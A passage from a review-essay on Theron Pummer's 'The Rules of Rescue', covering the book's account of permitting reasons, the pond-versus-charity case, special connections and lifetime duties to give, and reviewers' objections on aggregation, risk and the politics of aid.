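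This is ingenious, but *L* multiplies the $6000 as well. With the same numbers, saving the drowning stranger has the permitting force of a $360,000 loss. If $30,000 is enough to let you save one person fewer, $360,000 is more than enough to let you keep your money and leave the stranger to die. So the explanation for why you may go to the pond also seems to imply that the same person may walk past it. Pummer has already accepted something similar about Frequent NearPlus, where you may eventually stop paying $3000 to save people, but it is harder to accept when one stranger is drowning in front of you.

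One reply is that the pond rescue is a much smaller sacrifice overall than $6000. Most people would find it dreadful to watch someone drown whom they could have saved, and would remember it for years. Saving the stranger spares them that distress, while leaving the stranger to drown in order to donate adds it to the sacrifice of donating. With *C* very small and *C+* much larger, the argument supports the common verdict that you must not do nothing and may choose the pond.

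The reply works less well for people who have done very little. For someone who has never given anything and has no prospect of doing so, *L* is about 1, and switching to charity requires only the ordinary, modest sacrifice. Unless the horror of leaving the stranger is enough by itself to justify staying, this person would have to walk past the pond and donate. So a generous person could be free to save the stranger in front of them when a selfish one isn't. Few people would expect this, though perhaps it is less strange than it sounds, since the generous person has earned some latitude.

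### Special connections

Many donors have a personal reason for choosing one cause over another. In Cancer v. Malaria, you can give to a charity that fights cancer or to one that fights malaria, and the malaria charity would save more people with the same money. But you have a special connection to the fight against cancer, perhaps because you lost your mother to the disease and have raised money for research ever since.

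A connection of this kind can give you a permitting reason to choose the cancer charity, because giving up a project that matters to you is a loss and affects how your life unfolds. But the connection is to a cause, and the patients your money would save are strangers, just like the children with malaria. It is therefore much weaker than the connection that permits you to save your own child instead of two strangers. If your money would save one person from cancer or two from malaria, a deep attachment might be enough to make either choice permissible, but it is hard to see how it could be enough if the choice were between one person and a hundred.

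How much you have helped over your life matters here too. If you have already done enough, abandoning the cancer charity becomes a greater sacrifice, just as switching back on does. A donor who has spent decades supporting the most effective charities could then make an extra gift to cancer research with a clear conscience, while someone making their only donation has a weaker excuse.

### Why morality is not extreme

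Pummer holds that you have requiring reasons against almost everything you do with spare time or money. GiveWell (2026) reports that more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, and calculates that most of these deaths are preventable. Instead of watching a film, you could be helping to prevent some of them. On his view, neither distance nor the number of other people who could help removes these reasons.

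Pummer thinks you may spend an evening watching a film at home only because you have permitting reasons strong enough to justify it. *The Rules of Rescue* claims that only adequate permissions based on cost and autonomy leave us free to pursue our own plans. Most people, by contrast, assume that an evening at home needs no justification. Pummer thinks that without these permissions, morality would be nearly as demanding as act consequentialism takes it to be. Anyone who doubts that cost and autonomy can justify so much has to find another way to limit morality's demands, or accept that those demands will take over their life.

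Pummer also considers what changes if your money is not rightfully yours. Losing $6000 of your own can justify not helping, but a thief can't justify keeping $6000 on the grounds that he would miss it. Some philosophers argue that people in rich countries owe much of their wealth to past theft, or to economic rules that still harm the poor. If they are right, many people have much weaker permitting reasons to keep what they have. Returning such money would presumably not count towards the sacrifices that eventually let you stop helping. If you owe the money to a particular person, you should pay that person, even if a malaria charity could do more good with it. Even then, you could not take a rich neighbour's money and donate it, because Pummer defends strong constraints against stealing in order to help.

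### Must you be an effective altruist?

The book ends by applying the argument about charities to whole lives. Suppose two ways of living would involve the same sacrifices, but you would help far more people in one of them. The sacrifices can't justify choosing the life in which you help fewer people, just as losing your legs can't justify saving one person instead of two when you would lose them either way. Many of us are well enough off that we have to help a good deal over our lives, so it might seem that many of us have to be effective altruists.

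Pummer's conclusion is weaker than that. He claims that many of us must either be effective altruists or help at least as much over our lives as if we had done the minimum required of one. Someone who would give away half their income as an effective altruist doesn't have to help that much if they don't become one. They only have to help as much as if they had done the least that an effective altruist in their position would have to do.

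Pummer assumes a baseline of 10 percent of income as an illustration and does not derive the figure. Someone who earns $75,000 a year for forty years earns $3 million in all, and 10 percent of that is $300,000. Giving that amount would save 100 people through charities that save a life for $3,000, or 50 through charities that save a life for $6,000.

A donor with no special connection to the second group of charities has no good reason to choose them. Giving them $300,000 would involve the same sacrifice and leave 50 more people to die. A donor who prefers them could still match the effective altruist by giving $600,000, which is 20 percent of their income. They could also divide their money, for instance by giving $200,000 to each group, which would save about 67 people through the first and 33 through the second and take a little over 13 percent of their income. These donors can't complain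 that 20 percent is too much, because they could have met the requirement with 10 percent.

Special connections complicate the question of how much a person must help over a life, and it matters whether the person acquired them responsibly. Some connections, such as those that come from losing a parent to cancer, are not chosen. But people do choose which committees to join and which causes to build their lives around, and they can often foresee that these commitments will take money and time from more effective work. If every new attachment lowered the amount of help required, people could reduce what they owe by forming attachments to ineffective charities. A responsible person considers how much they will still be able to help over their life before taking on such commitments, and makes up the difference elsewhere if the commitments take a lot of money or time.

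For other people, the total itself may be too high. Someone who spends their savings caring for a disabled child has not been irresponsible, but may have no way to save 100 strangers without an unreasonable sacrifice. Pummer's claim is about *many* of us, so it does not have to cover this person.

Giving money is also only one way to meet the requirement to help. A doctor who moves to a hospital with few staff, or an official who gets a safer vaccine approved sooner, may save more than 100 people without giving anything to charity. If so, they have helped at least as much as the effective altruist who donates 10 percent, even if they have never compared charities.

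## What reviewers and other philosophers have said

Three philosophers have reviewed *The Rules of Rescue* for academic journals, and all of them think it well worth reading. Violetta Igneski of McMaster University reviewed it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in April 2024, Daniel Muñoz for *Mind*, and Hayden Wilkinson for the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. Muñoz has written with Pummer on conditional obligation, and Pummer commented on drafts of Muñoz's and Wilkinson's reviews. Muñoz still raises more objections than either of the others.

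Wilkinson particularly welcomes a case for effective altruism that doesn't rely on some outcomes being better from an impartial point of view. Defenders such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill have tended to rely on that idea, and critics of effective altruism have often targeted it. Muñoz admires Pummer's analysis of permitting reasons and is surprised that nobody had put it so clearly before. He says it seems outrageous that a wrong act could deserve praise, but he can't fault Pummer's argument that it can. He concludes that Pummer has found either a bizarre moral possibility or a paradox in our ordinary idea of blame. Igneski thinks the book offers an attractive picture to people who believe in strong duties to help but don't think we must always do the most good.

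### Walking past the pond

In Pond v. Charity, Pummer's rules require you to leave the drowning stranger and donate the money to save two distant people, unless something else is relevant. Igneski rejects this verdict and expects many readers to do the same, which is awkward for a theory built on common intuitions. The exception for risky diffusion doesn't apply here, because the donation is certain to save two people.

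Pummer replies that something else usually is relevant. For someone who has done enough over their life, the burden of returning to charitable giving can justify going to the pond. But a person who has only one chance in their life to help anyone can't appeal to that burden, so Pummer has to accept the verdict in their case. He could say that our horror at the verdict is a response to seeing the victim, which he thinks makes no difference to whom you must save. Igneski could answer that the horror is evidence that seeing the victim does make a difference.

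This disagreement matters less for the choice between charities. Nobody is drowning in front of a donor who is deciding where to send $6000, so a reader who agrees with Igneski about the pond can still think the donor should save two distant people instead of one.

### The method of cases

Igneski is also not entirely satisfied with a more general feature of the book's method. At each main step, Pummer allows that readers who don't share his reaction to a case may replace his explanation with a different one. This does at least let them see which later conclusions they can avoid.

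Separately from his earlier reply to Pummer, Sinclair (2024) makes a more damaging criticism in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*. He agrees that distance, vividness and the presence of other possible helpers don't matter in themselves. But he thinks they often indicate whether you have registered and engaged with a person's plight, which does matter.

Sinclair supports this with two cases. In one, George, who is in New York, dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts whose aneurysm ruptures during the call. George would do wrong if he didn't call an ambulance, even though Roman is far away and out of sight. In the other, you are cycling to work and fail to notice that a five-year-old has slipped through a school's faulty gate and is about to fall into a river. You are near and could save the child if you were on the lookout. Sinclair thinks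 that riding on is not the kind of wrong you would do by ignoring the child in Singer's pond, even if you have warned the authorities for years that the gate would eventually lead to a child's death.

Sinclair explains these verdicts with a theory of requiring reasons. If you ignore such a reason, others may presume that you have failed to give someone the basic recognition every person is due, and may demand an explanation. A permitting reason can defeat that presumption, as the loss of your legs would. On this account, the cyclist who says "I didn't see" had no requiring reason, so this is not a permitting reason. Most people who know about global poverty resemble the cyclist who knows about the gate. They know that children will die, but don't know of any particular child in danger. The phone cases in the book can't settle the matter, because they describe people who know all about the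 stranger's emergency and so have already engaged with it.

An obvious response is that failing to pay attention can itself be wrong. Sinclair agrees in the case of a parent who never checks on a child in the bath, but points out that we expect parents to watch their own children. To extend the point to strangers, Pummer would need a theory of how much attention we owe them, and the book avoids theories of that kind.

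Pummer has another reply available, because the book separates whether an act is wrong from whether the agent deserves blame. He can say that the child's danger gives the cyclist a requiring reason and that ignorance is an excuse. It also seems doubtful that you must be aware of a *particular* child to have such a reason. Suppose a passer-by shouts to the cyclist that one of the pupils is in the river round the bend. The cyclist doesn't know which pupil it is, but obviously has to stop. Someone who reads that a donation would probably save a child this year is in some ways closer to this cyclist than to the one who noticed nothing.

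If Sinclair is right, his objection applies to the book's central argument. If there are no requiring reasons to help distant people, it isn't wrong to keep your money or to send it to a charity that saves fewer of them. The claim about *where* to give is somewhat safer, since anyone comparing two charities has presumably thought about the people each would help. The claim that requiring reasons count against an ordinary evening at home is harder to defend. Sinclair allows that his theory may be mistaken, and that failing to donate may be a wrong of some other kind. He concludes that Pummer can't avoid deeper moral theory.

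Sinclair also warns that an argument like Pummer's, which rules out differences between ponds and charities one at a time, could always be undermined by a difference nobody has thought of. *Saving and Letting Live* (2025), an article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, proposes a difference between saving someone and merely letting them live, and argues that it helps explain why failing to rescue a drowning child seems different from failing to give $4000 to Oxfam. Pummer would presumably want to test this proposal with a pair of cases that differ only in this respect.

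### What permitting reasons rest on

Pummer compares permitting reasons to a breakwater that holds back a tide of requiring reasons. Igneski asks how we can tell whether the breakwater is high enough, and why we should expect the two kinds of reason to balance at a moderate level of sacrifice. Comparing what each kind rests on would help answer these questions. In *The Rules of Rescue out now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pummer bases requirements to help on the prevention of serious harm to people in danger. He has no equally direct account of what grounds permissions based on autonomy.

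The claim about choosing between charities doesn't need one, because the donor loses the same amount either way. Igneski's question is much harder to avoid when Pummer discusses how much people must help over their lives. The book gives little reason to prefer his illustrative 10 percent to 1 percent or 40 percent.

Muñoz also asks how a personal sacrifice could remove the requirement to rescue a stranger without removing the reason to do it. In Costly Rescue, you would lose your legs by saving the stranger, so the stranger's danger doesn't create a requirement. The danger still counts in favour of the rescue, which is why the rescue would be admirable. By contrast, if you learned that the stranger was an actor in no danger, you would have neither the requirement nor the reason. Muñoz doesn't regard his question as an objection to Pummer's analysis, which he thinks is useful whatever the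 deeper explanation turns out to be.

Muñoz objects to the way the book connects autonomy with how your life unfolds. Suppose you will die unless you take an unwilling stranger's spare kidney. Taking it would change how your life unfolds, so autonomy might seem to favour the theft. Pummer answers that autonomy never gives you a permitting reason to violate someone's rights, though the cost to you sometimes can. For example, perhaps you may roll a boulder onto a stranger's hand if that is the only way to save your own life. Muñoz finds the limit on autonomy plausible but says that Pummer can't explain it.

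Muñoz adapts another case from the philosopher Helen Frowe. A shark is chasing you and another swimmer when you come across an unowned canoe with room for only one person. Whoever stays in the water will lose a leg. Frowe thinks you may not take the canoe just because you swim faster, and that ideally the two of you would toss a coin. On Pummer's view, you apparently may take it even if the other swimmer needs it more, because both cost and autonomy favour doing so.

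Muñoz would instead base all permissions on rights. On this view, you may keep your own kidney and may not steal someone else's because people have a right to their own kidneys, whereas nobody has a special claim to the canoe.

Two of the book's cases are a problem for this proposal. You own both the aspirin in your pocket and the foot you could use to kick the log in Costless Rescue, yet you may not refuse to use either to save a life. Ownership alone can't explain why you may refuse to give up your legs but not the aspirin. A defender of rights has to add that some rights protect things that matter more to their owners, and then seems to need something like Pummer's measures of cost and autonomy. Rights may still explain why your permissions don't extend to another person's body.

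Muñoz agrees with Pummer that it is wrong to save one person when you could save two for the same loss of your legs, although your legs are yours in both rescues. The same reasoning would apply to money, which is yours whichever charity you choose. Basing permissions on rights could also weaken the case for effective giving, but Muñoz doesn't draw that conclusion.

Muñoz also considers someone choosing whether to become a humanitarian doctor or a philanthropist banker. This person would save more lives and be better off overall as a banker, but Pummer thinks they may still choose medicine, on grounds of autonomy. Muñoz wonders whether ordinary personal sacrifice could justify the choice instead, since the banker's life is worse in *some* respects even if it is better overall. Pummer's later Feature Choice View, which requires the options to differ in their valuable features, is fairly close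 to this suggestion.

### Adding people together

Pummer's claim that you must save B and C instead of A depends on adding together the reasons to help different people. Muñoz, who is more sceptical about this than many philosophers who reject consequentialism, says Pummer defends it well against objections but gives sceptics no new reason to accept it.

One quick argument for saving the greater number is that saving B and C is better than saving B alone, so if saving B alone is morally equivalent to saving A alone, saving B and C must also be better than saving A. Pummer rejects this argument, and Muñoz agrees that it is hopeless, because A and B are different people and neither can substitute for the other.

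A better argument, which Frances Kamm had already made, concerns harm. Even if you may save your own life in a way that harms one person, few people think you may do so in a way that harms many. If the number of people matters when we harm them, it would be strange for it not to matter when we save them. This gives Taurek's followers some reason to doubt their view, but they could reply that different rules apply to harming people and helping them.

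The reviewers disagree about the individualist permitting reasons that let you save A's life instead of B's life and C's finger. Wilkinson finds the idea fascinating, and notes that views based on impersonal good struggle to explain why you may save one group of 100 people when you could instead save a different 100 and also spare someone a hangnail. Muñoz expected Pummer to use the idea of parity, which the philosopher Ruth Chang developed. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, so a small improvement to one needn't make it the better choice. A slightly higher salary, for example, needn't settle a hard choice between two very different careers. Muñoz finds it odd that, on Pummer's account, saving B's life and C's finger is better even though you may save A instead.

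Muñoz also asks why Pummer still needs permitting reasons based on cost. If what is at stake for each person supplies a permitting reason, so should what is at stake for you. The book's cases suggest an answer, which is that your own losses justify more than another person's equal losses do. You may keep your own legs instead of saving a stranger's life, but if you could save either A's legs or B's life at no cost to yourself, you would have to save B's life. But Taurek denied this difference, and Muñoz wants an argument for it.

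Many philosophers who think the number of people helped matters also believe that no number of headaches could outweigh a death. For them, Pummer suggests adding harms together only when they are similar enough to the harm on the other side. Muñoz points out that such views can seem arbitrary and lead to inconsistent choices over time, problems the book doesn't discuss. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a critical commentary in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* that PhilPeople lists among Kirsten Mann's publications, examines how this restriction on adding harms fits with individualist permitting reasons. It calls those reasons interesting and potentially very constructive, but concludes that combining the two ideas will take more work than Pummer suggests, and that he hasn't yet shown the permitting reasons to be plausible.

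These difficulties matter most to a donor who has to compare deaths with much smaller harms. If two charities both prevent deaths and one prevents twice as many, the harms are as similar as they could be, so only people who reject adding harms altogether, as Taurek does, can object to adding them.

### Small chances and statistical lives

Muñoz regards the treatment of risk as the book's main weakness, and Wilkinson agrees that it gets too little space for something present in every real rescue. (Wilkinson also thinks that Pummer argues too quickly for the permission to stop attending to distant need, and for a ranking of how much blame two kinds of misguided altruist deserve. The permission matters for Pond v. Charity, while the ranking is a side issue.)

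Muñoz illustrates the problem with two lotteries. One gives Alan a 99 percent chance of being saved. The other picks two people at random from ten billion and gives them a 99 percent chance of both being saved. Pummer favours the second lottery because it will almost certainly save two people rather than one. But some philosophers hold an *ex ante* view, on which we should compare what each person stands to gain at the time of the choice. Alan's chance of living rises by 99 percentage points, while everyone else's rises by about one in five billion. If we may add only similar claims together, the tiny claims can't outweigh Alan's, and we must save him. So Pummer can't prefer the second lottery while both allowing this restriction on adding claims and accepting the ex ante view.

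Pummer would presumably reply, as he does about diffusion in general, that the people who will die without your help have as much at stake as Alan, even though nobody yet knows who they are. Muñoz recognises this as an *ex post* view, one based on the claims people will turn out to have, but says that Pummer doesn't argue in the book for choosing it over the alternative.

There is a good argument against combining the ex ante view with limited adding. Suppose a health service can either treat one patient, who will otherwise die, or vaccinate a million people, each of whom has a one in 5000 chance of dying without the vaccine. Vaccination would save about 200 lives. If a one in 5000 chance of death is too small to count against a life, the two views together imply that the service must treat the one patient, which most people would find very hard to accept.

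The objection also does not affect many choices between charities. Suppose two gifts of the same size would pay for malaria medicine, one for 570 children and the other for 1140, raising each child's chance of living by one in 570. Each child's claim is the same size, so even the opponent of Pummer whom Muñoz describes can add the claims and conclude that the second gift is better. The dispute matters when a donor must choose between prevention for many people and treatment for a few identifiable patients.

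### The politics of aid

Igneski thinks Pummer missed an opportunity to discuss how institutions make charity different from a rescue at a pond. Larry Temkin, in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), draws on the economist Angus Deaton's criticism of development aid in *The Great Escape* (2013). Temkin argues that giving to aid charities doesn't do the most good and may do more harm than good. Unlike pulling someone out of a pond, aid can impose rich people's ideas on poor people and discourage the growth of local institutions that answer to the people they serve.

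The book's principles can accommodate this worry. Muñoz notes that Pummer claims that we have strong reasons to help only where our efforts will probably save lives and are unlikely to cause significant harm. If Temkin is right about a particular charity, Pummer's rules count against supporting it. The objection could therefore greatly reduce the number of real charities that meet these conditions. An estimate of how many deaths a programme prevents is not enough to answer it, because the programme might also weaken a government's accountability to its citizens.

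Pummer discusses injustice only to argue that other people's responsibility for poverty doesn't excuse you from helping. That argument doesn't show whether donating is a good way to respond to an unjust system.

Monique Deveaux's criticism, in *Poverty, Solidarity, and Poor-Led Social Movements* (2021), would apply even if every charity did what it claimed. Igneski takes from Deveaux the concern that concentrating on what rich people must do sidelines poor people, though their political subordination is central to poverty and they can act against it themselves. A defender of the book can say that Pummer asks what individuals with money and time must do, and that supporting a movement led by poor people could be one way of doing it. But his account of risk makes that option harder to defend, because supporting a political movement is often a case of risky diffusion, where he thinks the reasons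 to help may be weaker. A donor who followed the book could prefer malaria medicine to political change for that reason alone.
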